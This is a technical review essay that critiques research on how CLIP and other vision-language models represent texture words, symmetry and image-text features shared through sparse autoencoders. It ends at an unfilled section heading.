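Several words can fit one picture, such as "veined", "stratified" and "cracked" for a slab of marble. Asking about all 46 other words for every picture would have cost too much, so Cimpoi and colleagues asked only about words that often accompany the picture's main word. Five people answered each question, and the researchers kept a word if its estimated probability of being correct was at least 60%, roughly three votes out of five. About ten questions per picture were enough to find every applicable word for at least 75% of pictures.

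A match in DTD thus means that people judged an adjective to fit, not that anyone measured the pattern's spacing or regularity. Tests of CLIP usually count only the main word as correct, so a model that labels a "woven" picture "knitted" is marked wrong even if both words fit. DTD may also overstate CLIP's ability, because search engines had already linked these pictures to these words, and CLIP learned from pictures and text on the web.

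People use a much wider vocabulary when they can choose their own words. For *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), five people described each DTD picture in at least five words. Their descriptions covered colour, shape, style and material as well as pattern, and 655 phrases appeared ten times or more.

### Regular, random and self-similar patterns

One texture word can cover several kinds of pattern. One kind is regular repetition, as in the row of pixels 100100100…, where 1 is dark and 0 is light. A copy shifted by three pixels matches the row everywhere, while a copy shifted by one pixel matches it at only a third of the positions.

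A random texture has the same statistics everywhere but no fixed spacing. If each pixel independently has a one-in-three chance of being dark, a shifted copy matches the original at about 5/9 of the positions, whatever the shift.

Self-similarity across scales is a different kind of repetition. Replacing each 1 in 101 with 101 and each 0 with 000 gives 101000101, whose outer thirds are small copies of the original pattern. Repeating the replacement adds smaller copies, but the pattern never repeats at a regular interval.

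The DTD words do not follow these divisions. "Chequered" and "honeycombed" imply a regular arrangement, and "blotchy" an irregular one. "Dotted" and "striped" allow both, so "striped" fits the banded vase whether or not its bands are evenly spaced. None of the 47 words means self-similar across scales, although a picture labelled "veined" may show branches that resemble the whole.

### Three clusters of texture descriptions

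In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) sought to adapt CLIP to new tasks without changing its weights, by adding a trainable border of pixels around each picture. A single border might not suit every kind of class description, so they clustered the descriptions of the DTD classes and trained one border for each cluster.

The researchers had 20 descriptions per class from a language model, or 940 for DTD. CLIP's text encoder turned each one into a vector e, and an algorithm called k-means sorted the vectors. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance

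Σₖ Σ_{e in cluster k} ‖e − μₖ‖²

where μₖ is the centre of cluster k.

Cai and colleagues list the three classes closest to each cluster centre. They describe the first cluster ("interlaced", "frilly" and "swirly") as layered patterns, the second ("bumpy", "flecked" and "blotchy") as spots, and the third ("interlaced", "woven" and "crosshatched") as interwoven patterns.

The third group is easy to recognise because all three words suggest crossing strands or lines. But "interlaced" is also the closest class to the first centre, at a distance of 7.70 compared with 6.19 for the third. K-means puts each description in exactly one cluster, but the 20 descriptions of a class can lie near different centres, so the division between layered and interwoven patterns is not sharp. The published lists name only eight of the 47 classes, so it is unclear whether "knitted" and "braided" were grouped with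 "woven".

K-means always returns the number of clusters it is given. Cai and colleagues tried one, two and three, and chose three because it gave the highest accuracy on validation pictures, 95.2% compared with 87.6% for one. Three was also the largest number they considered when making this choice, so the result is weak evidence of how many natural groups exist. On test pictures, the three borders reached 65.5% and a single border 65.3%. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so the grouping evidently did little to help CLIP recognise textures.

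These descriptor clusters were computed only from text, although pictures shaped CLIP's text encoder during training. The descriptions may also share wording or contain class names, which would bring their vectors together regardless of how the classes look. To test whether the clusters match visual features, researchers could cluster the pictures separately and count how often the same pairs of classes end up together.

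### Which texture pictures are neighbours

de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, studied the visual side with the same dataset. They made three synthetic versions of every DTD picture:

- a simple version in black and white squares, which reproduces one statistic of 2 × 2 blocks of pixels
- a grey version, which reproduces correlations between fine and coarse detail at several orientations
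- a colour version, which reproduces correlations between the features of VGG-19, a convolutional network

The researchers then examined whether two pictures that are neighbours in one version are also neighbours in another. Their measure, Information Imbalance, is the kind of score that Palacios and colleagues used to compare pictures with captions. If n(i) is the nearest neighbour of picture i in representation A, and rankᴮ is that neighbour's closeness rank in representation B, the score is

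Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σᵢ rankᴮ(i, n(i))

With N = 5,640 pictures, unrelated representations give an average rank of about 2,820 and a score of about 1. De Paolis and colleagues averaged the scores for the two directions and plotted 1 − Δ, so high values mean agreement.

For CLIP, agreement among the photographs, the grey version and the colour version was at least 0.9. It was about 0.35 between any of these and the simple version, and close to zero for random noise. The self-supervised DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next pixel, showed the same pattern. In VGG-19, agreement between any two kinds of picture was no more than about 0.1.

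Even a score of 0.9 corresponds to an average rank of 282, so a picture's nearest neighbour in one version is, on average, only in the closest 5% in the other. Still, DINOv2 and iGPT learned without text, so a network does not need words to keep similar textures together.

de Paolis and colleagues attribute the difference from VGG-19 to the transformers' attention. Another explanation is that they averaged each transformer's activations over all patches, which removes information about where things are, but describe no such step for VGG-19. The synthetic versions move the elements of a texture to new places. If VGG-19's activations kept their positions, its neighbours could change even if it represented the texture itself equally well.

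The researchers also compared the models with 51 people. Each trial showed three grey pictures for a fifth of a second, two of one kind of texture and one of another, and the person picked the odd one out. People told two textures apart more easily when a model's neighbours for the two agreed less. The correlation was 0.96 for CLIP and DINOv2, 0.94 for iGPT and 0.66 for VGG-19.

These correlations are based on only six pairs of texture types. Three of the pairs include the simple version, which people could usually tell apart from the others, so a model that only separated its crude black and white squares from everything else could also score highly. With six points, the gap between 0.66 and 0.96 could be due to chance.

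A result in the study's appendix matters more for words. The researchers trained linear classifiers to name the 47 classes from activations for the photographs. These classifiers failed on the synthetic versions, even though neighbours in the transformers largely agreed for two of the three versions. One possible reason is that the activations for the synthetic pictures are all shifted by the same vector, which would leave their neighbours unchanged but could move every point across a classifier's boundary. A direction that identifies "braided" in photographs may therefore stop working in synthetic copies, although the copies remain grouped in much the same way.

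### Texture in image vectors and in models' answers

A model can match two samples of a texture without having a word for it. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) built LAS&T, a collection made from shapes and textures that a program extracted from photographs. In the texture test, a model receives an image with four panels and picks which of B, C and D has the same texture as A. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. In a related test, the panels show three-dimensional objects covered in simulated materials.

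Eppel and colleagues also tested CLIP and DINOv2 without asking questions, by choosing the panel whose image vector had the highest cosine similarity to A's. They call this vector a "descriptor", but it is not a word. They then trained a small network on the frozen vectors to extract information about texture or material. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Method | Flat texture, same outline, black background | Flat texture, new outline and background | Material, new object and background |
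|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP vector | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| CLIP vector with trained network | 98% | 78% | 54% |
| DINOv2 vector | 80% | 28% | 27% |
| DINOv2 vector with trained network | 82% | 51% | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 83% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 88% | 91% |
| People | 99% | 98% | 93% |

The similarity between CLIP vectors was almost useless for matching textures when the outline and background changed. The trained network raised the score from 36% to 78%, so the vectors contained much of the texture information, but other properties of the picture had obscured it. A low cosine between the vectors for a picture and the word "woven" could have the same cause.

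With the trained network, CLIP did better than DINOv2 on flat textures but worse on materials. These results do not support a general claim that training with text helps or harms how well a model represents texture.

Without any training on the task, GPT-4o did better than the network trained on CLIP's vectors. This may be because large models can work from many visual tokens, as LLaVA does, instead of a single vector. Eppel and colleagues could not test this explanation because they could not inspect GPT-4o's internal features. The large models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have closed the remaining gap with people.

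The models answered with single letters, which show little about their vocabulary. When prompted to explain their choices, they listed properties such as stripes, metal and rock, but these explanations do not establish which features produced the answers.

In a further test with shapes, Eppel and colleagues had one model describe each panel separately and a second model choose the match from the descriptions alone. With plain colours and rotated shapes, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 90% from the pictures and 84% from descriptions. With textured shapes and backgrounds, it scored 58% from the pictures and 68% from descriptions. The researchers conclude that the model's internal representation contains little useful detail beyond what it can put into words. Similar scores don't establish this, because the two methods could succeed on different pictures. The researchers did not repeat the experiment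 with textures in place of shapes.

Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026), in *Instruction Distillation*, provide a partial substitute. They gave two open models examples, either as labelled pictures or as rules the same model had written from those pictures, and asked them to name DTD textures. Each rule listed general visual cues, differences from similar classes and a likely confusion. With one example, Gemma 3 was right 71.6% of the time from a picture and 76.6% from a rule. With ten, its accuracy rose to 83.2% from pictures and fell to 72.4% from rules.

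Jindal and colleagues suggest that additional rules repeat one another, while additional pictures keep adding visual information. If so, texture words describe a class roughly but miss some of its variety. However, CLIP selected the examples by their similarity to the test picture, and copying the label of the nearest one would often give the right answer, so the scores do not measure Gemma's own texture vocabulary. Without examples, Gemma gave the correct DTD word for 13% of pictures. It also scored 11% on foods, so it may often have answered with words outside the official lists.

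### Which words CLIP can link to an object

Another way to compare kinds of word is to map where in a picture CLIP finds evidence for each one. Grad-ECLIP, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, developed, does this with the last attention layer of the image encoder. In simplified form, the importance of patch i is

Hᵢ = λᵢ Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c

where vᵢ_c is the patch's value in channel c, w_c measures how strongly that channel affects the match between picture and text, and λᵢ measures how strongly attention draws on the patch.

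The researchers applied it to 50 pictures from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. For a phrase such as "red object", they compared the heat map with the true outlines of the red objects. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for colour words, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location.

Only two of the five measures they used give exactly this order. On the other three, shape narrowly beats colour, material beats shape, or location narrowly beats size. Colour's lead is still fairly convincing, because the cosine puts colour words at a disadvantage. CLEVR has eight colours but only three shapes and two materials, so a colour word usually applies to fewer objects, and the cosine tends to be higher for words that apply to more of the picture. For example, a uniform heat map has a cosine of 0.2 with a target that covers 4%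 of the picture, and 0.4 with one that covers 16%.

Location words had the weakest effect. Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the heat map matched the sphere on the left. In a separate analysis of 1,000 common caption words, Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP gave more weight to words that people rate as concrete. Concreteness accounted for 32% of the variation in weight.

The CLEVR objects had plain surfaces, and the material words referred to substances such as rubber and metal. The ranking therefore includes no words for repeated patterns, such as "striped" or "woven". If the finding about concreteness extends to these words, CLIP should respond more strongly to "striped" than to "regular" or "repeating", but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

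### Regular spacing and self-similarity remain untested

None of these studies changed the spacing of a pattern while keeping its elements the same, so they cannot establish whether CLIP or a larger model represents regular repetition separately from dense texture, or whether the word "regular" matches such a feature.

Cai and colleagues came closest on the text side. They used a language model to generate seven aspects of texture, including regularity, and trained a border with descriptions of one aspect at a time. Descriptions of regularity worked about as well as most of the others, and only those of "entropy" did clearly worse. But the language model wrote each description for a named class, so a sentence about the regularity of a honeycomb could help because it mentions honeycombs, even if the part about regularity had no effect on CLIP.

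The grey textures of de Paolis and colleagues preserve much of the structure of periodic pictures, which may partly explain the high agreement with photographs. The researchers did not score regular and irregular textures separately, so the agreement could equally come from contrast, coarseness or line direction.

A direct test of repetition could compare two pictures with the same number of identical dots, evenly spaced in one and scattered in the other. If CLIP links these phrases to spacing, its similarity score for "evenly spaced dots" should be higher with the first picture, and its score for "scattered dots" should be higher with the second. Researchers would need to test several spacings and dot sizes to rule out the possibility that CLIP is only responding to one familiar pattern, such as polka dots.

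Self-similarity across scales is harder to isolate, because the self-similar picture and the one it is compared with need the same amount of detail at every scale. For example, in the rows 101000101 and 110000011, each outer third has two dark pixels and the middle third is empty, but only the first row has outer thirds with the same form as the whole. None of the studies compared pictures that differ in this way, or tested words such as "fractal" or "self-similar".

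## Symmetry detection with CLIP and the words that help it

Researchers have not tested whether CLIP links words such as "regular" to even spacing, but they have trained it to find symmetry. *CLIPSym* (Yang, Rahman and Yeh, 2025) turns CLIP into a detector that marks mirror axes and rotation centres in photographs. The detector scores higher with text prompts than without them, and prompts made of everyday words such as "apple" and "coconut" do slightly better than "reflection axis". CLIP may have linked symmetry to the names of objects before this training, but the scores are weak evidence of its original associations because the detector uses the same prompts for every picture and training changes both of CLIP's encoders.

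### Shape words in captions

Yang and colleagues expected CLIP to be useful because captions often mention shapes. They asked GPT-4o for words related to shape and symmetry, and counted 34 of them in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs that may resemble CLIP's own training data. They report that around 10% of the captions contain at least one such word.

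"Ring" (4.3% of captions), "line" (2.0%), "arc" (1.5%) and "ball" (1.5%) make up more than four fifths of the total. Many of these captions probably have little to do with shape, since a ring is often jewellery and a line can be a range of products. "Arc" is ten times as common as "circle", so the count may include longer words that contain "arc", such as "architecture" and "March". The other 30 words together appear in no more than about 1.7% of captions.

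Shape words are also an indirect guide to symmetry. An oval is symmetric, but the word "oval" in a caption doesn't describe its symmetry. A parallelogram, also on the list, usually has no mirror symmetry. The list doesn't include "symmetrical" or "mirrored". Yang and colleagues think phrases such as "symmetry axes" are unlikely to appear in CLIP's training data, but they give no count. Even rare words can have many examples in a collection this large. "Icosahedron" appears in about 1,600 captions, which is only 0.0004% of them.

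### How the prompts change the patch features

CLIPSym divides a picture into 26 × 26 patches, and CLIP's image encoder produces a vector z_p for each. The text encoder turns each prompt t into a vector z_t. Two trainable linear layers convert z_t into a scale γ and a shift β, which CLIPSym applies to every patch:

z_p|t = γ(z_t) ⊙ z_p + β(z_t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the numbers in the same position of two vectors. If a patch has the vector (2, 1), and the prompt gives a scale of (1.5, 0) and a shift of (0, 1), the result is (3, 1). The prompt has increased the first number and replaced the second with a constant.

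A small transformer then passes information between patches so the model can compare one side of an object with the other. CLIPSym repeats these steps for each of its 25 prompts and takes a weighted average of the results. The last part of the network turns this average into a heatmap showing the probability that each pixel lies on an axis or at a rotation centre.

The prompts never vary, so the scales and shifts are constant once training ends. Storing these 25 pairs of vectors and deleting the text encoder would not change any heatmap. The text therefore gives the detector no information about what is in a particular picture. The scales and shifts may still bring out useful parts of the patch vectors, but trainable numbers with no connection to language could do the same.

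Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that language helps. They assume that CLIP's image features differ from ideal ones by noise and an offset δ(t) that depends on the prompt. Setting γ to 1 and β to δ(t) removes the offset. The argument assumes from the start that the prompt contains the missing information. With fixed prompts, the offset is the same for every image, so a constant learned without text would remove it equally well.

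### What the rotation-equivariant decoder adds

Rotating a photograph rotates its symmetry axes. The decoder is designed to rotate its output when its input rotates, a property called equivariance that InceptionV1's curve detectors acquired only approximately through training. It makes eight copies of the patch grid, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, applies filters rotated to match, and averages over the orientations. Yang and colleagues prove that rotating the patch grid by 90 degrees rotates the heatmap by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover CLIP's image encoder, whose patch vectors may change in other ways when a picture is rotated.

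Replacing the equivariant decoder with an ordinary convolutional one lowered the F1 score for reflection from 66.5 to 62.9. An ordinary decoder with eight times as many channels scored 64.9, so decoder size may account for more than half of the difference. For rotation, the equivariant decoder scored 25.1, the ordinary one 24.2 and the larger ordinary one 24.4.

### Detection with and without text

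Yang and colleagues tested CLIPSym mainly on DENDI, which has 2,493 pictures with annotated reflection axes and 2,079 with annotated rotation centres. They calculated F1 from individual pixels, using the heatmap threshold that gave the highest score. The table compares CLIPSym with reduced versions of it and with EquiSym, an earlier detector that does not use text.

| Detector | Pretraining | Reflection F1 | Rotation F1 |
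|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPSym | CLIP | 66.5 | 25.1 |
| CLIPSym without text | CLIP | 63.7 | 17.7 |
| CLIPSym without text | ImageNet | 54.8 | 9.0 |
| CLIPSym | none | 32.1 | 4.7 |
| EquiSym, published score | ImageNet | 64.5 | 22.5 |
| EquiSym, rerun by Yang and colleagues | ImageNet | 61.7 | 22.0 |

The version with text scores 2.8 points higher for reflection and 7.4 higher for rotation. It also scores 5.0 and 3.3 points higher on two smaller reflection datasets, so the improvement is unlikely to be specific to one test. But the version without text also lacks the 25 sets of scaled and shifted patches and the learned weights that combine them. Replacing the prompts with 25 trainable vectors would have separated the effect of language from that of these extra components, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

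CLIP's pretraining matters more than the prompts. Even without text prompts, it gives a reflection score 8.9 points higher than ImageNet pretraining. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's larger and more varied training data. To test whether the captions themselves helped, they would need to compare CLIP with an encoder trained on a similar number of images without text. *Symmetry Strikes Back* (2024) uses frozen DINOv2 features to predict the symmetry planes of three-dimensional objects. Its stated reason is that CLIP focuses more on what objects are than on their geometry.

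Detectors with similar pixel scores can also differ widely in how well they locate whole axes. Yin et al. (2026), in *ARD-REFSM*, report a reflection F1 of 65.5 on DENDI for their detector, one point above EquiSym's published score. On a test of each axis's angle and position in 101 DENDI pictures, their detector was right 40.6% of the time and EquiSym 26.7%.

### Object names and symmetry phrases

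The prompt test has gaps of this size. Yang and colleagues used an automatic labelling tool to get 2,081 common names from DENDI's pictures, then combined the names into prompts.

| Prompts | Reflection F1 |
|---|---|
| "reflection axis" | 64.4 |
| "symmetry axes in the image" | 64.8 |
| 1 prompt of 25 common names | 65.8 |
| 25 prompts of 1 name | 65.3 |
| 25 prompts of 4 names | 66.5 |
| 25 prompts of 16 names | 65.9 |
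| 50 prompts of 4 names | 65.4 |
| 50 prompts of 16 names | 64.4 |

Fifty prompts of 16 object names did no better than the two words "reflection axis", though more names might be expected to help if CLIP stored symmetry with object names. This also counts against the idea that adding trainable prompts always improves the detector. Among the single prompts, the one made of common names scored one point higher than the better symmetry phrase, but it was also several times longer.

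Choices unrelated to words had effects of a similar size. Changing the number of orientations in the decoder made the score vary between 64.3 and 66.5, almost the same range as across all the prompts in the table. Yang and colleagues also tried different numbers of prompts, prompt lengths and random combinations of names. Reporting the best result from such a search tends to exaggerate how much better the best set of prompts is.

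That set includes "damage", "take", "deliver" and "out", which makes an explanation based on objects less convincing. Only three of its 100 entries ("tennis racket", "stone building" and "bowl") are among the first 100 on the published list of common names, while a random draw from the full list would contain about five. Even the single prompt of common names includes "white", "sit" and "attach".

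Yang and colleagues suggest that common names direct the model towards regions with symmetric objects, and that using several prompts together reduces noise. They support this with heatmaps of two pictures, made before training, in which grouped prompts highlight the objects better than other prompts do. However, the new decoder had not yet learned to find symmetry, so these heatmaps are weak evidence about what the words contribute.

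A fairer test would keep 25 prompts of four words and change only their content, comparing object names, symmetry phrases and random strings of letters, with 25 trainable vectors as a further control. Researchers would need to choose the best set of each kind on validation pictures and repeat the training several times. If random strings also reached 66.5, the meaning of the object names would not explain the score.

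### Why fine-tuning obscures the original vocabulary

Training CLIPSym also updates CLIP's image and text encoders. Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by freezing one or both encoders while training the decoder. With both frozen, the detector scored 59.4. Training only the text encoder gave 58.9, training only the image encoder gave 65.3, and training both gave 66.5.

The frozen score of 59.4 is the most informative about the original model. It is far above the 32.1 for training from scratch, so CLIP's unaltered features contain much that helps to locate axes. They may not include a feature for symmetry, though. The decoder has its own transformer and learns from 1,750 annotated pictures, so it could work out the symmetry from separate features for edges and their positions. Yang and colleagues don't report a frozen version without text, so it is unclear whether the words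 contributed to the score.

Training the encoders adds another 7.1 points. During this training, the image encoder may learn new features for symmetry, and the text encoder can move "apple" or "reflection axis" to a vector that suits the detector. Yang and colleagues intend the prompt vectors to change, and describe them as evolving towards the concept of symmetry. So a prompt's success after this training doesn't show that CLIP already connected its words with symmetry.

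If the image encoder was trained in both cases, adding fixed text vectors from a frozen text encoder raised the reflection score from 63.7 to 65.3, and training the text encoder added the last 1.2 points. The first gain doesn't require the text encoder to learn anything about symmetry, and it could come from having 25 different scales and shifts.

### Symmetry in frozen encoders

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* offers more direct evidence, because its probes leave the encoders unchanged. Its symmetry images show vertical columns with curved edges, and in some columns the left and right edges mirror each other. Like the study's convexity images, each picture has a version with the textures or colours swapped.

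Probes trained to separate figure from ground in photographs performed almost at chance on these images. The probe for CLIP-L chose the symmetric region for 52.8% of patches. When the researchers trained probes on the column images, accuracy rose to 72.6% for CLIP-L, 74.6% for the large version of SigLIP 2 (a newer image-text model) and 81.8% for DINOv2-L. CLIP's patch features thus contain some information about mirrored edges, but figure-ground probes trained on photographs use little of it.

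Models don't need training with text to encode this information, since DINOv2 had more of it than CLIP. The large version of MAE reached 79.4%. These models also differ in their training images and patch sizes, so the comparison doesn't show that captions make symmetry harder to represent. The probes also identify symmetric regions without connecting them to any word.

Woehrer (2026), in *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring*, tested frozen vision networks in another way, though not CLIP. Each method compared the features of a picture with those of its mirror image. It succeeded when it gave the true axis a higher score than a shifted or rotated axis in the same picture. The measure was

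skill = 2 × AUC − 1

where AUC is the average share of wrong axes that the true axis outranks. A method that outranks 11 of 12 wrong axes has a skill of 0.83.

The best deep network reached that level on pictures with one main axis. A classical method that counts edge directions in small regions reached 0.80 and ran about 300 times faster. Even a direct comparison of pixels scored 0.64. Much of the symmetry detection comes from comparing the picture with its mirror image, so a network can do well by preserving the positions of edges, even if none of its features detects symmetry. Woehrer found that early or middle stages usually worked better than the deepest ones. A trained detector can succeed with features that would do poorly in a fixed comparison, partly because its decoder learns which features to compare.

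### Symmetry questions for current models

Answers from larger VLMs have so far provided little evidence either way. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a yes-or-no task on whether the silhouette of an object made from blocks is symmetric. The best of 16 models was right 61% of the time, GPT-5 60% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51%. Always giving the more common answer would score 58%, and six of the 12 open models scored exactly that when they answered without extended reasoning.

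People did no better, with 53.3% of 30 volunteers answering correctly, although the small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The task therefore seems unsuitable for showing that models cannot detect symmetry. Recognising symmetry in a flat drawing could be much easier than judging silhouettes of a three-dimensional object.

The study also found that a probe could recover information that the model often got wrong in its answers, as with arrow directions in Qwen3-VL. A probe on the image vectors entering Qwen3.5-27B's language model recovered the number of blocks of every colour for 65% of objects, but the model gave all the counts correctly for only 3%. Wrong answers about symmetry would therefore also leave open whether the image vectors encode it.

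*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read a picture both before and after a 180-degree rotation, but failed to predict the rotated version from the original. A model with this weakness could not reliably recognise rotation symmetry by predicting how a shape would look after rotation, though it might still recognise familiar symmetric shapes.

The wording of a prompt can also change the result greatly. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested whether the video generator Veo 3 could complete patterns to make them symmetrical. Its success rate on the first attempt differed by 40 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for shapes such as hearts and letters, and by 64 points for random patterns. A single prompt about symmetry is therefore a poor test of what a model represents.

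### Matched pictures of one object

A better test would use pairs of pictures that differ only in symmetry. For example, two vases could each have two identical dents. On the symmetric vase, the dents would be at the same height on opposite sides, and on the other vase, one dent would be lower. The object's name, colour and area would also stay the same. If the test instead compared an intact vase with one dented on one side, CLIP might respond to the damage rather than the asymmetry.

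Researchers could then measure how frozen CLIP matches each picture with "a symmetrical vase" and "a lopsided vase". If S is the symmetric picture and A the asymmetric one, the useful quantity is

Δ = [cos(S, "symmetrical") − cos(S, "lopsided")] − [cos(A, "symmetrical") − cos(A, "lopsided")]

where each word stands for its full phrase. Suppose the symmetric vase has cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 with the two phrases, and the asymmetric vase has 0.26 with both. Then Δ is 0.02. A general preference for either phrase cancels out, as does any effect of the word "vase" that is the same for both pictures.

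If CLIP matches the words to symmetry, Δ should be positive for most pairs, including unfamiliar shapes and pictures with tilted axes. The test should also use several pairs of phrases and include objects that are usually asymmetric, such as jugs with one handle. Researchers could show larger VLMs the same pictures and ask whether each object is symmetrical or lopsided, varying the order and wording of the choices.

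To find the feature responsible for Δ, researchers could use half of the objects to estimate a symmetry direction in CLIP's activations, then remove that direction when testing the other half. If the direction represents symmetry, removing it should bring Δ close to zero while leaving CLIP able to distinguish a vase from a jug. Removing a random direction should leave Δ almost unchanged.

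## Whether images and captions share one dictionary of features

CLIPSym's scores are weak evidence about CLIP's original links between words and form, because training changed both encoders. Sparse autoencoders leave the encoders unchanged. Researchers have trained them on the final image and caption vectors from CLIP and similar models, so that one dictionary has to describe both. If striped pictures and sentences about stripes activate different entries, the model may have two features, or the autoencoder may have split a single feature in two.

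Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how many features images and captions share, partly because of the autoencoders. None of the studies compares words for form with words for objects.

### The gap between image and text vectors

A picture and its caption are rarely close together in a joint embedding space. Image vectors occupy one narrow cone and text vectors another, a separation called the modality gap (a modality is a type of input, here images or text). Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the gap in six models, using vectors of length one. On web images with captions, the average image vector and the average text vector were 0.72 apart in CLIP ViT-B/32 and 1.08 apart in SigLIP 2. A linear classifier could tell CLIP's image vectors from its text vectors without error.

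CLIP's loss allows such a gap because it depends on comparisons. Adding one vector c to every text vector changes an image v's dot product with each text by the same amount, v·c, so the image's best match stays the same. The ranking of images for a given text also stays the same if c has the same dot product with every image.

A dictionary has to account for the gap between images and text. It can contain a few entries that mark an input as an image or a text, alongside shared entries for its content, or it can contain separate image and text entries for each concept.

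### Single-modality features and the bridges between them

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on vectors from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 (which learns by predicting images and text piece by piece). For each model they used 600,000 vectors of pictures and captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 4,096 entries, about five of which were active for each input.

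Five training runs on SigLIP 2 produced quite different dictionaries, with an average similarity of 0.16 between matched entries. But the 512 entries that accounted for about 99% of the total activation had a similarity of 0.92. The commonly used features are therefore stable, while rare ones, such as a feature for yaks, may not reappear in a second run.

To find out whether a feature belongs to one modality, the researchers computed its modality score:

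mᵢ = E_image(zᵢ) / [E_image(zᵢ) + E_text(zᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and E is the average over images or texts. A score of 1 means the feature fires only on images, and 0 means it fires only on text. In all four models the scores clustered near 0 and 1, and more so when stronger features were given more weight.

The single-modality features are weaker evidence against a shared dictionary than they appear, because many of them point in directions that hardly distinguish images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder selecting only a few entries per input. Suppose an entry has a dot product of 0.34 with captions about giraffes and 0.30 with pictures of giraffes, and needs 0.32 to be among the strongest five. It fires only on the captions, although it is almost as well aligned with the pictures. The autoencoder can therefore turn a small difference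 in the model into a modality score of 0.

Features that fire on different modalities can still work as a pair. The bridge score of an image feature i and a text feature j is

Bᵢⱼ = E[ zᵢ(image) zⱼ(caption) ] × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where the average runs over matching pairs and dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. If feature i fires with strength 2 and feature j with strength 3 on half of the pairs, and is otherwise silent, the average product is 3. With a cosine of 0.4 between their directions, the bridge score is 1.2. Two features that always fire together but point in unrelated directions have a score of 0, as do two similar features that never fire on the same pair.

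Adding up the whole matrix shows what it measures:

Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ = E[ (Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ) · (Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ) ]

The right-hand side is the average similarity between a reconstructed picture and its reconstructed caption. Each bridge score is therefore the contribution of one pair of features to that similarity.

Two features can have a high score without meaning the same thing. Features for "man" and "street" might fire so often in COCO that their average product would be high even with shuffled captions. Subtracting the scores for shuffled pairs would leave the part that depends on each image having its own caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues present bridges through examples and an interactive map that connects clusters of related image features to clusters of related text features. They don't report how much of the total similarity these links explain.

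### Equal energy as a sign of a shared feature

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that an ordinary autoencoder can miss shared features in the model. Many different dictionaries reconstruct the same vectors about equally well, so training needs another criterion for choosing among them. They propose the Iso-Energy assumption, under which a feature shared by images and text should have the same average squared strength, or energy, in both.

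E_image(zₖ²) = E_text(zₖ²)

Equal energy in images and captions suggests that a feature is shared but doesn't prove it. A feature that fired on striped pictures and on sentences about cats would have equal energy in both if stripes and cats were equally common.

The training rule uses more information than the equation, because it compares each picture with its own caption:

loss = reconstruction error − β × average cosine(z_image, z_caption)

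If a picture activates only the first of two entries and its caption only the second, their codes might be (3, 0) and (0, 3), which have a cosine of 0. If the caption's code is instead (2, 0), the cosine is 1. The extra term therefore favors codes in which a picture and its caption use the same entries in similar proportions. Its weight β has to be small, around 0.0001. In tests on CLIP, lower values had almost no effect, while values above 0.001 produced entries that activated on every input, making the codes agree without representing anything.

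Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the aligned autoencoder on artificial data with known features. When the shared features had the same direction in both modalities, the match between learned and true activation patterns rose from 0.29 with the ordinary autoencoder to 0.52 with the aligned one. When the directions differed between modalities, both autoencoders scored about 0.8. The extra term apparently helps the autoencoder find shared features without producing false ones, at least at this low weight.

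They then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million web images with captions. To measure the role of shared features, they divided the total bridge score of pairs with at least one two-modality feature by the total for pairs with none. The table gives this ratio and the effect of removing single-modality features from the aligned dictionary. Recall is the share of COCO pictures and captions matched correctly among 256 candidates.

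| Model | Bridge ratio, ordinary | Bridge ratio, aligned | Recall before removal | Recall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 61.7% | 57.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 67.8% | 63.3% |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 63.6% | 58.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 63.6% | 60.0% |

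The paper concludes that two-modality features carry the entire alignment between images and text, but its ratios support a weaker claim. A ratio of 16.58 means that pairs with a two-modality feature contribute about 94% of the bridge total, while a ratio of 1.48 means they contribute only about 60%. The definition of a two-modality feature is also broad, since it includes any feature with between 5% and 95% of its energy in images. The training term rewards overlapping codes, so it raises the ratio partly by design.

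The results also depend on the choice of autoencoder. The ordinary version in the table uses matching pursuit, which picks the best-fitting entry, subtracts its contribution and repeats. Another ordinary autoencoder reached a ratio of 2.71 on CLIP with a dictionary eight times as large and 50 active entries instead of 20, while the aligned one reached 2.69. Shared features can therefore emerge without an alignment term.

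### What happens without the single-modality features

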